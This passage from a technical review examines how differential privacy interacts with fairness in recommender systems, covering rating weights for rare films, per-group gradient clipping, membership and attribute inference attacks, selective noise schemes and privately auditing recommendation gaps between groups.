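Chien and colleagues instead keep each user's 50 rarest films among those that get vectors. On MovieLens 10M at ε = 10, this lowered RMSE from 0.870 to 0.854, closing about a fifth of the gap to the non-private model's 0.785.

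### Giving each rating a weight

Krichene and colleagues give each rating a weight, whereas a cap either counts a rating in full or drops it. The program multiplies a user's contribution to a film's sums by the weight, then adds noise of a fixed size. If everyone who rated a film has the same weight for it, the weight cancels out when the program solves for the film's vector. A larger weight therefore reduces the effect of the noise without changing the vector the program is estimating.

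Privacy limits the weights. If *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of user *i*'s rating of film *j*, then for every user the squared weights must satisfy

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² ≤ β,

where the sum covers all the films she has rated. For one round of learning and ε up to ln(1/δ), it is enough to set β = ε² / (8 ln(1/δ)). The squares come from the L₂ sensitivity, which sets the size of Gaussian noise.

Small reductions in the weights of many films can therefore allow a large increase in the weight of one. Suppose every user has rated 49 popular films and one rare film, all with weight 1. Halving the weights of the 49 popular films frees enough budget to raise the rare film's weight to about 6.

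In an earlier example, noise of 105 in each sum changed a film's value from 0.8 to −37 if it had 100 ratings, but only to 0.82 if it had 10,000. If the rarer film is given a weight of 6, its noisy value becomes (480 + 105) / (600 − 105) = 1.18, which is still wrong but much closer to 0.8. Halving the popular film's weight changes its noisy value only from 0.82 to 0.84.

### The best split between two films

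To find the best weights, Krichene and colleagues derived an upper limit on the extra squared error that the noise causes, added up over all ratings. If everyone uses the same weight *ωⱼ* for film *j*, and *nⱼ* people have rated it, this limit is proportional to

Σⱼ 1 / (ωⱼ² nⱼ).

The task is then to minimize this sum while keeping every user's squared weights within β. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it.

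Take a catalogue of two films. Film A has 10,000 raters. Film B has 100, all of whom also rated A, so only these 100 people have to divide their budgets. Let *a* and *b* be the squared weights of the two films, and set β to 1 for simplicity. The problem is to minimise

1/(10,000a) + 1/(100b), with a + b = 1.

At the best split, moving a tiny amount of budget from one film to the other does not change the sum. This happens when 1/(10,000a²) = 1/(100b²), so *b* is ten times *a*. The table gives each film's part of the sum, multiplied by 10,000.

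| B's squared weight compared with A's | A's part | B's part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 200 | 202 |
| 10 times as large | 11 | 110 | 121 |
| 100 times as large | 101 | 101 | 202 |

Although B has only 1% as many ratings as A, the total error is lowest when B gets more of the privacy budget. The best split reduces the total by 40% compared with an equal one. B's part nearly halves. A's part becomes more than five times as large, but it started so low that the increase adds little to the total.

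This solution leaves some budget unused. The 9,900 people who rated only A use only one eleventh of theirs, so at ε = 1 their own data has a guarantee of about ε = 0.3. They could give A a larger weight without taking any budget from B. The privacy rule allows different users to have different weights for the same film, but the error limit above assumes that each film has the same weight for everyone who rated it. With unequal weights, A's vector would also mostly reflect people who hadn't rated B, which could make predictions about A less accurate for B's audience.

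### Choosing weights without seeing who rated what

An operator can't use the solution to this problem directly, because the constraints come from everyone's rating histories and the weights could reveal them. Krichene and colleagues therefore assume that each film's raters are a random sample of all users. Under this assumption, their solution depends only on *nⱼ*, the number of people who rated film *j*, and makes the film's squared weight proportional to 1/*nⱼ*.

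For the two films above, this formula would make B's squared weight 100 times A's, which is no better than an equal split, as the last row of the table shows. The formula keeps the average user within budget, which works well if most people have a similar mix of popular and rare films. But in the example, B's large weight counts only against the budgets of B's 100 raters, not those of the other 9,900.

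In their experiments, Krichene and colleagues made each weight proportional to *nⱼ*^(−μ) and tried values of μ from 0 to 1. A μ of 0 gives every film the same weight, and a μ of 1/2 gives the formula's weights. Accuracy was usually best with μ between 1/4 and 1/2. If one film has 100 times as many raters as another, that range makes the rarer film's squared weight 10 to 100 times the other's.

The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the assumption about random raters. If a user's squared weights add up to more than β, the program scales all of her weights down until the squares add up to β. Someone whose total is 4β has all her weights halved. This probably affects people with many ratings of rare films most, so the model learns less from each of their ratings than it would with the formula's original weights.

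The number of people who rated a film can also be private. Some services publish view counts, and relying on those uses none of the privacy budget. Otherwise, the program has to use part of the budget on noisy counts. In these experiments, the counts took 12% of the budget at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 20, measured on a related privacy scale called Rényi differential privacy.

Noisy counts are least reliable for films with few ratings, which are the ones that most need help. If a count can be off by up to *s*, the error limit for a film with *n* raters can grow by a factor of up to 1 + 2*s*/*n*. With *s* = 10, this factor is 1.002 for a film with 10,000 raters but 3 for a film with ten. The noise can be much larger. In Chien and colleagues' best model for MovieLens 10M at ε = 1, the noise in the counts had a standard deviation of 100, so a film with 50 ratings could easily have had a noisy count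 of 150.

### Which films gained

Krichene and colleagues tested weights for predicting ratings on MovieLens 10M and for recommending lists of films on MovieLens 20M, where the most popular 10% of films hold 86% of the training data. On both datasets, weights gave better results than either random sampling or keeping each user's rarest films, whether the model was trained with DPALS or DP-SGD. The improvement was larger on MovieLens 20M, where weights considerably narrowed the gap between private and non-private accuracy.

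They also sorted the films by popularity into five groups of equal size and measured accuracy for each. For MovieLens 10M at ε = 1, they report how much weights reduced RMSE in four of the five groups, compared with keeping each user's rarest films.

| Group of films | RMSE falls by at least |
|---|---|
| Rarest fifth | 21.6% |
| Second rarest fifth | 23.7% |
| Second most popular fifth | 22.8% |
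| Most popular fifth | 8.4% |

Even the most popular films gained here, because a film in the top fifth of this catalogue may still have only a modest number of ratings and so can benefit from a better use of the budget. A larger μ generally helped the two rarest groups and harmed the most popular one, as expected from the theory. The improvement shrank as ε grew, because less noise was added.

On MovieLens 20M, recommendations improved clearly for every group of films except the most popular. However, rarer films were judged on longer lists. A popular film counted as a success if it appeared in the first 20 recommendations, while a film from the rarest fifth only had to appear in the first 100. Few people look that far down a list, so the gains for rare films may be smaller in practice.

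At ε = 1, the researchers used each model to find the films most similar to *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, a Japanese animated film with 2,151 ratings. When the model kept each user's rarest films, the results included *The Terminal* and *Kill Bill*. With weights, all six results were Japanese animated films. The method made little difference for *The Shawshank Redemption*, which had 47,518 ratings, and both private models gave mixed results for *Interstellar*, which had 1,048. The researchers chose these examples themselves, and every film they looked up had more than 1,000 ratings, so the examples don't show what happens to a film with 50.

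All these results are about accuracy for films. Krichene and colleagues don't compare groups of users, so we can't tell how much of the improvement went to people with niche tastes. They probably gained the most, because more of the films they like are rare.

### Lower total error is not the same as fairness

The weights help rare films because doing so lowers the total error. If helping them raised the total, the same method would favour popular films instead. In the example, each film's part of the sum covers all of its ratings. Dividing by the number of raters gives an error per rating of 0.0011 for A and 1.1 for B at the best split. B's error per rating is still 1,000 times A's, down from 10,000 times with equal weights.

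An alternative is to protect whichever group does worst by training the model to minimise the highest average loss of any group, instead of the total loss. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (2024) begins the formal study of this aim under differential privacy. If each film is a group and its loss is the error per rating, the best choice for A and B is to make the two errors equal.

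That would require B's squared weight to be 10,000 times A's. The error per rating would then be about 1 for both items. B's would fall only slightly, from 1.1, because its raters already devote ten elevenths of their budgets to it. A's would rise about 900-fold, from 0.0011, and the total error would be 83 times as high as at the best split. Almost nobody gains from this last step towards equality. It corresponds to μ = 1, which clearly reduced overall accuracy in the experiments by Krichene and colleagues.

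A less extreme rule could limit the error for rare films and minimise the total error within that limit. The operator would have to choose an acceptable limit, and some films would exceed it however the budget was divided. Even if B's 100 raters used their whole budget on B, its error per rating would be 1. Only more raters, a larger ε or public information about the film could lower it further.

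Esipova and colleagues use another definition of fairness, which requires that adding privacy reduce performance equally for every group. A recommender can meet this definition and still serve one group badly if it already did so before noise was added.

### Clipping each group differently

In DP-SGD, an operator can give a group more influence on the model by clipping that group's gradients less. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* proposes DPSGD-F, a version that sets a separate clipping limit for each group in every batch.

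1. The program counts how many of each group's gradients are longer than a base limit C₀, and adds noise to the counts.
2. It divides the share of long gradients in the group by the share in the whole batch. If the result is *r*, the group's clipping limit is C₀ × (1 + *r*).
3. It clips each gradient to its group's limit, then adds noise scaled to the highest limit of any group.

Suppose 20% of all gradients are too long, but the share is 60% in a small group and 19% in a large one. The small group's limit is then 4C₀ and the large group's is 1.95C₀. Everyone's gradients get the noise needed to hide a contribution of 4C₀, so the large group's privacy is stronger than stated, with an ε roughly half the stated value. Unequal weights also give stronger privacy to some people, in this case those who rate only popular films.

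The researchers tested the method at ε = 6.55 on the handwritten digits, with only 500 images of the digit 8. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost compared with training without privacy.

| Method | Loss on the 8s | Loss on the 2s | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, clipping limit 1 | 68.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, clipping limit 5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Reweighting by group size | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
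| DPSGD-F, base limit 1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

DPSGD-F reduced the accuracy loss on the 8s from 68 points to 4 and also improved accuracy on the 2s. But raising the limit for everyone achieved most of this improvement, so much of the original gap came from a limit that was too low. With a limit of 5, ordinary DP-SGD was slightly more accurate overall than DPSGD-F but less accurate on the 8s. Reweighting by group size made the losses almost identical, partly by doubling the loss on the 2s.

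These tests used digits and census records, not recommendations. The method also needs to know which group each example belongs to, which Demelius and colleagues gave as one reason for testing a different remedy. If the groups were popular and rare films instead of men and women, a service could label each example by its film, without collecting personal traits. It would still need private counts to decide which films are rare.

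Another drawback of clipping compared with weights is that it can bias what the model learns even without noise. Krichene and colleagues note that this bias is hard to bound mathematically, and that earlier work on favouring rare items through clipping or sampling gave no bound.

### Publishing rare items and diversifying lists

Later work has used similar weights to decide which items a system can mention at all, because some items, such as the name of a playlist that only one person uses, could identify someone. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) aims to publish as many items from users' data as possible without exposing such items. Each user's squared weights can total at most 1, and an item is published only if its total weight across users, plus noise, passes a threshold. Popular items often have more weight than they need, so the program moves some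 of the excess to other items, which gives less common ones a better chance of passing.

*Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise to only part of each user's data instead of dividing a budget that covers all of it.

An operator can also try to add variety when choosing the final items. *Fast and Private Max-Sum Diversification* (Zadicario and Milo, 2026) presents private methods for picking a set of items that is both relevant and varied. The methods score a set by adding its relevance to the differences between its items, and a setting controls how much each counts. In one example, relevance is the share of customers who bought at least one of the chosen products, and two products differ more when they have fewer subcategories in common.

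They used this to pick six healthcare products from Amazon data. The set chosen for relevance alone included three essential oils and covered 15% of customers. The private method replaced two of the oils with shoe insoles and an instrument for looking into ears. Coverage fell only to 14.5%, while the diversity score rose from 0.20 to 0.31. The method can protect privacy with little loss of coverage here because one customer among many barely changes the coverage of any set.

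This method chooses one set of products for everybody, such as a page in a catalogue, rather than a personal list for each user. It also doesn't specifically favour rare products, since a varied set can consist entirely of popular ones. Zadicario and Milo point out that including a niche product could reveal that a customer has a rare medical condition, so a private method has to be cautious about such products.

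An operator could reorder a private model's personal lists by public features such as genre without using more of the privacy budget. This could give rare films more exposure, but if noise has ruined their vectors, the system still can't predict which users would enjoy them.

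## Are some users more exposed than others, and can noise be limited to them?

Some users are probably more exposed than others, but which ones depends on what the attacker wants to learn. Unusual histories are the easiest to detect in a recommender's training data, while typical ones make it easiest to guess a trait such as gender. Researchers have tried adding noise only for the users or ratings they consider most at risk, which can preserve accuracy. But the other users and ratings then have no formal protection, and some are easy to expose.

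### Was this person's data used?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a recommender's training data included a particular person or interaction. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys these attacks and treats those on single interactions as the more serious kind, because knowing that someone bought a certain medicine reveals more than knowing that she uses the shop.

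*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) introduced the first attack of this kind on recommenders. It needed only a user's history and the list of items recommended to her. The attacker measured the distance between the two, and trained an imitation of the recommender, called a shadow model, to learn which distances were typical of members, the users whose data trained the system. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) removed the need for a shadow model. Its attacker concludes that the system used a user's data if her recommendations are closer to her own history than to the most popular items, which anyone can find by opening an empty account. This attack needed less computation than the earlier ones and was far more accurate at low false-alarm rates.

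The reasoning fails if a service can personalise lists for people whose data it never trained on, as He and colleagues say some modern recommenders can. Joint differential privacy doesn't limit this kind of attack, because it doesn't cover Chloe's own list.

*RecPS* contains a more careful test that targets single interactions. To find out whether a service trained on Ben's rating of a documentary, the attacker takes these steps.

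1. Train many shadow models, each on a random half of the available data.
2. Take the models whose half left out Ben's rating, and record how strongly each one recommends the documentary to him.
3. Fit a bell curve to those scores.
4. Check where the real system's score falls on the curve.

Suppose the scores without his rating average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the real system gives 2.5. That is three standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 740 times. A high score alone would prove little, because the documentary's popularity or Ben's other tastes could explain it. The comparison accounts for both, since they also affect the shadow models.

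Differential privacy limits every attack of this kind. Ignoring δ, the share of members an attacker detects can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members she wrongly flags as members. At ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, she can detect at most 2.7% of members. *RecPS* estimates risk in systems without noise by working backwards from an attack's detection and false alarm rates. If an attack detects a rating 20% of the time with 1% false alarms, the rating's risk score is ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3. A better attack could give a higher score, so a low score doesn't prove that a rating is safe.

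In practice, adding enough noise to stop these attacks has greatly reduced recommendation accuracy. He et al. cite a federated recommender in which local noise made an attack up to 67% less effective but cut accuracy by 65%. In a centralised recommender, noise reduced the attack's success by 40% and accuracy by 90%. Training the recommender to make members and non-members look alike to a simulated attacker reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 37.8% and accuracy by at most 12.7%. This method loses less accuracy for the protection it provides, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other attackers.

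### Histories in a language model's prompt

A recommender built on a language model can use personal data without training on it. The operator puts examples of users' histories into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, and the model imitates them. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks that test whether a prompt contains a particular person's history. One exploits the model's memory of items in the prompt, and the other inertia in its recommendations. They tested both attacks on open-source language models with three recommendation datasets and concluded that the threat is realistic.

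According to the survey, telling the model to keep the examples private stopped some attacks but not these two. Using a second program to check the output, and generating a new answer if it found private information, also had limited success. The pattern of recommendations can itself leak information, so there may be no revealing sentence to remove.

Private training wouldn't help either. DP-SGD protects the data used to train the model, but the histories in the prompt are added later, without noise. If Ben's history is among the examples used to generate Chloe's recommendations, her list depends directly on his raw data, and the training guarantee doesn't cover that use. An operator would have to protect the prompt separately, along with any stored memory of users the system uses.

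### Guessing a trait from ratings

In attribute inference, the attacker already has some of a person's data and wants to guess a trait she hasn't disclosed, such as her gender, age or politics. It doesn't matter whether the recommender trained on her data.

*AttriGuard* (2018) describes how an attacker can infer people's gender from their film ratings. The attacker collects ratings from people who publicly state their gender, and turns each person's ratings into a row of numbers, with 0 for films they haven't rated. The attacker then trains an ordinary classifier to predict gender from these rows, and applies it to people who kept their gender private. *RAID* (2025) describes the same procedure and adds that attackers could infer political views or sexual orientation.

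Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026) measured how well such an attack works in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*. A small neural network predicted gender from MovieLens ratings with a balanced accuracy of 0.743. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of women and the share of men classified correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5 even though 72% of these users are men. On Bookcrossing, a set of book ratings, the network predicted whether readers were under 32 with a balanced accuracy of 0.658.

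The attacker may not need the ratings. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022) studies inference from recommendation lists alone, whereas earlier attacks combined the lists with a user's profile or the system's internal vectors. The service itself may also be the attacker. In *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013), the recommender repeatedly asks a new user to rate whichever item is expected to reveal the most about a private trait. It can do this without making its recommendations worse, so the user has no reason to notice.

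### Why differential privacy need not stop it

Differential privacy doesn't hide the population-wide patterns the classifier relies on, such as which films appeal mostly to women. *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2021) adds noise both to users' data and during training, and proves a formal ε guarantee. But even this guarantee can't stop someone from drawing conclusions about a user from ratings that user has posted elsewhere.

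Adding noise to the ratings themselves helps more, but a long history contains many small clues. Suppose that half of the users are women, that 60% of women and 40% of men have watched each film in a certain group, that people choose the films independently, and that each user's device applies randomised response to every answer. The table shows how often an attacker who counts the "yes" answers would guess a user's gender correctly.

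| Films in the group | No noise | ε = 1 per film | ε = 0.1 per film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85% | 68% | 52% |
| 100 | 98% | 82% | 54% |
| 400 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 58% |

An attacker who sees a user's answers for 400 films, with noise added at ε = 1, does better than one who sees answers for 25 films without noise. The user can still deny any single answer, but not what the answers reveal together.

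A user-level guarantee would close this gap. If ε = 1 covered a user's whole report, someone who started with even odds on her gender could become at most 73% certain from the report, however many films it listed. But this would take far more noise and protect only the report. Anyone who saw her real ratings elsewhere, or her own recommendations, could still guess her gender from them.

### Who is easiest to expose?

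In *Privacy for All* (2018), Ekstrand, Joshaghani and Mehrpouyan asked whether privacy protection works equally well for everyone. They call protection fair if neither the probability of a failure nor the expected harm depends on whether someone belongs to a protected class, such as a race or religion. The harm can differ even when the probability is the same. For example, a gay man and a straight man might be equally likely to have their viewing histories exposed, but the gay man could lose his family as a result.

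One of their examples is a set of New York taxi records released in 2014. Someone combined the records with other public data and picked out four drivers who worked little during Muslim prayer times. The drivers' religion was visible because they took breaks when most others didn't. Recommenders can expose people too. Instagram's follow suggestions helped a journalist find a secret Twitter account of James Comey, then director of the FBI.

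*Privacy for All* is a position paper that raises the question of whether attacks on recommenders succeed more often against minorities, but it doesn't measure this. The way the attacks work gives some indication of the answer.

For membership inference, rare tastes should make people easier to detect. Dev's rating alone determines what the model learns about the silent comedy's audience, while one more rating of the space epic changes almost nothing. The attacks on the Netflix data and on related-items lists also worked best with obscure items. Obscure items may also be the most sensitive. In a health recommender, an example from He and colleagues, a record of treatment for HIV reveals much more than a record of treatment for flu.

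But the shadow-free attack might miss Dev. Recommenders often give people with niche tastes popular items that don't suit them, and a list full of popular items makes a user look like a non-member. His poor recommendations would then hide him from that attack, but not from one that uses the model's score for the silent comedy. Testing only one attack could therefore lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about who is at risk.

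Attribute inference is most accurate for typical members of a group. A woman who mostly watches films popular with men, for example, will often be misclassified as a man. A minority could still be more exposed if its members share distinctive tastes. Balanced accuracy can't show this, because a score of 0.74 could mean that the attacker is right about 74% of both men and women, or about 94% of one and 54% of the other. To apply Ekstrand and colleagues' definition, researchers would have to publish the accuracy for each group separately.

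Differential privacy sets the same upper limit, ε, on how much anyone's data can leak, which Ekstrand and colleagues note looks fair at first sight. But someone whose tastes thousands of others share may leak much less than the limit allows, while Dev may leak nearly that much. Noise therefore probably protects Dev more than it protects most people, which is a reason to ask whether most people need it.

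Removing the most exposed users can leave others more exposed. In the *RecPS* experiments, removing high-risk users raised the risk scores of some who remained, which researchers call the privacy onion effect. The cause is still an open question, but one possibility is that the model depends more on the users who are left. For example, if only two people have rated a rare film and one is removed, all the model's data about the film's audience comes from the other.

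### People who volunteer their data

The simplest way to limit noise is to let some users go unprotected. Xin and Jaakkola divide users into a public group and a private group. The service learns the film vectors from the public group's ratings and sends them to the private users' devices, which compute their own recommendations and send nothing back.

On MovieLens 10M, the ratings of the most active 1% of users, about 700 people, were enough to reach an RMSE of 0.876, close to the best this model achieved. For the same number of ratings, randomly selected users gave better accuracy than the most active ones because there were many more of them. The service therefore has to choose between exposing a few people's very long histories and a larger group's shorter ones.

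The private users reveal nothing at this stage, so their protection is stronger than any finite ε provides, at least until they click on a recommendation. But Xin and Jaakkola could bound the prediction error only for users whose ratings overlap enough with the patterns in the public data.

To use some information from private users, they designed a further method that departs from differential privacy. In one version, Ana's device first predicts her ratings for the films she hasn't rated. It then marks each film with a plus if she likes it more than average and a minus if she likes it less, and tosses one coin to decide whether to send the marks as they are or all reversed. Suppose her marks for three films are plus, plus and minus. The service receives either those marks or minus, minus and plus, so it can't tell from any single mark whether she likes the film. But it learns that she feels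 the same way about the first two films, which is the information it needs to improve the film vectors.

Accuracy improved as more private users took part, but the protection is fragile. If Ana has publicly praised the first film, anyone who sees her message can work out whether the coin reversed it, and so learn all her other marks. There is also no finite ε for her whole set of marks, because someone with the marks plus, minus and minus could never have sent either of Ana's two possible messages.

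### Noise only for the neighbours a system uses often

In *ReuseKNN*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2022) had the recommender system select which users receive noise. They used a nearest-neighbour recommender, which predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of similar people who have seen it. Each prediction could reveal something about those neighbours, so the researchers measured each person's privacy risk by the number of predictions they contributed to. On MovieLens, they classed people who contributed to more than about 93 predictions as vulnerable and added noise only for them, treating everyone else as secure.

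An ordinary system draws on many neighbours to make its predictions, so most of them pass the threshold. ReuseKNN draws on fewer by giving priority to neighbours who can serve for many predictions, such as people who have rated many popular items.

| Data | Vulnerable users, ordinary method | Vulnerable users, ReuseKNN |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, films | 80% | 24% |
| Douban, films | 97% | 34% |
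| Last.fm, music | 99.9% | 68% |
| Goodreads, books | 65% | 29% |
| Ciao, films | 8.0% | 7.9% |

On MovieLens, predictions were off by 0.80 stars on average without noise and by 0.83 with noise for everyone. The most accurate version of ReuseKNN reduced the error to 0.79, with noise for about a quarter of users. Part of that gain is unrelated to privacy, because the reused neighbours also gave better predictions when nobody received noise. On Last.fm, where ratings run from 1 to 1,000, noise raised the average error from 47 to at least 112 even with reuse, compared with 128 when everyone received noise.

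The number of predictions a user contributes to is a poor guide to what an attacker can learn about them. Dev is the only person who has rated the silent comedy, so he is the only possible neighbour for that film. If Chloe asks for a prediction, the system has only his rating to average and gives her exactly the 4 stars he gave it. He contributes to few predictions because his tastes are unusual, so the system classifies him as secure and adds no noise.

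Vulnerable users also get less protection than the stated ε suggests. For them, the system uses the real rating with probability 75% and otherwise draws a random one. Müllner and colleagues take the ratio of these two probabilities and get ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The usual definition compares how likely the same output is under two ratings the user might have given. On a five-star scale, a true 5 comes out as a 5 with probability 80%, and a true 1 comes out as a 5 with probability 5%. The ratio is 16, so ε is about 2.8 for each noisy rating. The first 93 or so uses of a vulnerable user's ratings have no noise.

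### Noise only for stereotypical ratings

Müllner, Kowald and colleagues apply noise to part of each person's history instead of to only some people. Their targeted method finds the ratings that most strongly indicate a chosen trait, using a measure from Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues' *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024). For gender, the measure is the share of women who rated a film minus the share of men who did, divided by the larger share. If 20% of women and 10% of men rated a film, the film scores 0.5 for a woman and −0.5 for a man.

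The program ranks each user's ratings by this score and applies noise to the most stereotypical ones. It keeps each of these ratings with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), and otherwise replaces it with a random rating of a film the user hasn't rated. The researchers varied the share of ratings treated this way from none to all, trained a form of matrix factorisation on the result, and had the neural network guess the trait from the treated ratings. They retuned the attacker for every combination of settings, which makes the test fairer than one with an attacker that isn't adjusted for the noise.

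The next table shows what happened when they treated every rating. Prediction error is the average distance between predicted and true ratings.

| ε | Ratings replaced | MovieLens, prediction error | MovieLens, attacker on gender | Bookcrossing, prediction error | Bookcrossing, attacker on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 0.686 | 0.743 | 1.179 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.699 | 0.744 | 1.182 | 0.650 |
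| 2 | 12% | 0.703 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.905 | 0.640 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.757 | 0.718 | 1.504 | 0.642 |

On MovieLens at ε = 0.1, the prediction error rose by 10%, but the attacker's balanced accuracy fell only from 0.743 to 0.718. The attacker kept about nine tenths of her advantage over random guessing. The average user has 166 ratings, and about 87 of them survive even at this setting, so the attacker still has plenty of clues.

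Treating only the most stereotypical 70% of each history worked better against this attacker than treating all of it. To see why, suppose a woman has rated ten films, six more popular with women and four more popular with men. If the program treats the seven most stereotypical ratings, it replaces about half of them with random films, which lean neither way on average. About three of the films popular with women and three or four of those popular with men remain, so the history is nearly balanced. If the program treats all ten ratings, about three of the films popular with women and two of those popular with men remain, so the history still leans towards women.

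Targeting is an improvement against this attacker. Treating 70% lowered the average stereotype score from 0.13 to 0.04 for a MovieLens history and from 0.25 to 0.12 for a Bookcrossing history. Choosing stereotypical ratings reduced accuracy no more than choosing the same number at random.

The Bookcrossing accuracy figures are harder to believe. Replacing 12% of the ratings with random ones cut the prediction error by 37%, while replacing 5% changed almost nothing. The researchers suggest that noise kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. That can happen, but it doesn't explain why the benefit appears so suddenly. They also split the data again for each setting and tuned the model separately for each ε, so the difference could arise because the model without noise was poorly tuned. Until someone explains these gains, they are not good evidence that noise improves book recommendations.

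The stated ε has the same problem as in ReuseKNN, since it describes the odds that a rating is real. For example, two MovieLens users might have 166 ratings each, identical except that one gave a documentary 5 stars and the other rated a different film instead. If every rating is treated at ε = 0.1, the first user's data still show 5 stars for the documentary with probability 52%. The second user's data show it only if the program adds it at random, with probability about 0.4%. The ratio is about 120, so the real ε for one rating is at least 4.8. The same setting protects people with short histories less, because fewer random ratings are available to hide a real one. For users with 20 ratings, the real ε is at least 6.9.

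Choosing what to treat also uses private data. The program needs users' genders to calculate the scores, which Müllner, Kowald and colleagues acknowledge as a risk, and it adds no noise to this step. The choice can also reveal a user's gender. If an attacker knows some of Ben's real ratings and sees that his ratings of items popular with men often disappear from the treated data, while his ratings of items popular with women never do, she can conclude that he is a man.

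The results could differ with another attacker. The attacker in this study saw users' treated ratings, as an operator would if users' devices added the noise. One who saw only recommendations would have different information. The researchers also tested only one kind of recommender. Escobedo and colleagues tested a related method on three kinds, using film and music data. The method randomly altered users' histories to make them less stereotypical, which reduced the leakage of traits while keeping accuracy about the same. Another approach leaves the histories unchanged and removes the trait from the vectors a model learns.

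### Who bears the remaining risk

Selective protection moves risk from some people or ratings to others. Xin and Jaakkola's public users at least agree to this. In ReuseKNN, the operator sets the threshold, and people with rare tastes can end up without noise because the system seldom uses their ratings. Nobody asks for their consent, and telling them they are "secure" is misleading.

Volunteers who make their ratings public also create risks for others. To train a classifier that guesses gender, an attacker needs ratings from users who have disclosed theirs, and the public group could supply them. The attacker can then use the classifier on private users if he can find some of their ratings. Volunteers can agree to share their own histories, but they can't consent to these inferences on other people's behalf.

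With the targeted method, the risk depends on which trait the operator chooses to hide. Suppose a man has rated several films about leaving a strict religion. If men and women watch these films equally often, a program that protects gender may leave his ratings of them unchanged, even though they could be the ratings he most wants to hide. The operator could protect religion too, but would then need to know users' religions, and adding noise to more ratings would reduce the accuracy that selective noise was meant to preserve.

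Letting users choose for themselves also has drawbacks. *RecPS* proposes giving people a risk score for each interaction so that they can withdraw the riskiest ones. If these are mostly ratings of rare items, the system loses the data most useful for recommending those items, and their remaining fans may become easier to detect. Ekstrand and colleagues ask whether some groups must make more effort than others to get the same privacy. Someone with a stigmatised illness would have to keep checking her scores, which a user with nothing sensitive in her history could ignore.

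An operator can treat ratings unequally and still protect every user. Krichene and colleagues weight some ratings more heavily than others but keep every user's whole history within the same limit. A targeted method could start from such a guarantee and add extra noise to ratings that reveal a trait. It would have to select those ratings privately too, and it would lose more accuracy than the selective methods tested so far. But if it failed to identify a user at risk, that user would have the basic guarantee instead of none.

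## Can fairness be checked and enforced when group membership is private?

For large groups, a service can measure a gap in recommendation quality from noisy or encrypted group data, as LinkedIn does for race. For a group of a hundred people, the noise can hide a real gap or produce a false one. Methods for enforcing fairness this way are less developed, because researchers designed the main ones for classifiers, not recommenders.

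A service can't tell whether women get worse recommendations than men unless it knows which users are women. Kowald needed data that recorded gender to show that algorithms amplify popularity more for women. Many remedies, including DP-Fair, also require knowing who is in each group. But users may want to hide their gender, ethnicity or health.

Laws can create the same problem. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro point out in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) that credit card companies may not ask about an applicant's race, yet must prove that they don't discriminate. Voluntary surveys produce little data. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members from such a survey (Osoba, He and colleagues, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, 2026).

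### How noise can hide a gap

Suppose one group of users gets an average NDCG of 0.35 and everyone else gets 0.40. A trusted operator knows who is in the group and wants to publish the group's average with differential privacy. Each user's NDCG lies between 0 and 1, so if the group's size is public, one person can change the group's total NDCG by at most 1. The operator adds Laplace noise to this total and divides by the group's size. We can ignore the noise in everyone else's average if they far outnumber the group.

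| Group size | ε | Average error from noise | Chance that the gap disappears or reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Practically zero |

At ε = 0.1, the typical error for the group of 100 is twice the gap. Even if the two averages were equal, the audit would have a 30% chance of falsely showing the small group at least 0.05 behind.

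Small groups are hard to audit even without privacy protection. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for 100 people varies by about 0.03 by chance. At ε = 1 the privacy noise is smaller than that, so it makes the audit only slightly harder. But privacy loss accumulates over repeated audits. Weekly audits at ε = 0.1 would reach a total of 5.2 in a year if the losses are simply added.

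### Collecting group labels with randomised response

In that example, the operator still knows who belongs to the group. To avoid this, each user's device can apply randomised response to the group label before sending it, an approach that Mozannar and colleagues study. With *k* groups, the device reports the true label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other labels at random. With two groups and ε = 1, 73.1% of reports are true.

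False group labels make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 10,000 women have an average NDCG of 0.35 and 10,000 men have 0.40. If about 27% of the people in each reported group are mislabeled, the average is 0.363 for those who report "woman" and 0.387 for those who report "man". The measured gap is 0.023, less than half the real gap of 0.05.

The operator knows how often labels are false, so it can correct the averages. Mozannar and colleagues do this for the error rates of classifiers, by inverting a matrix that describes how the groups mix. The same algebra works for average NDCG. With two groups and a probability *p* of a true report, the formula is

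women's average = [p·T_W − (1 − p)·T_M] / [p·N_W − (1 − p)·N_M],

where N_W and N_M are the numbers of people who report each label, and T_W and T_M are the totals of their NDCG scores. In the example, this gives

(0.731 × 3,634 − 0.269 × 3,866) / (0.731 × 10,000 − 0.269 × 10,000) = 0.35,

which is the true average.

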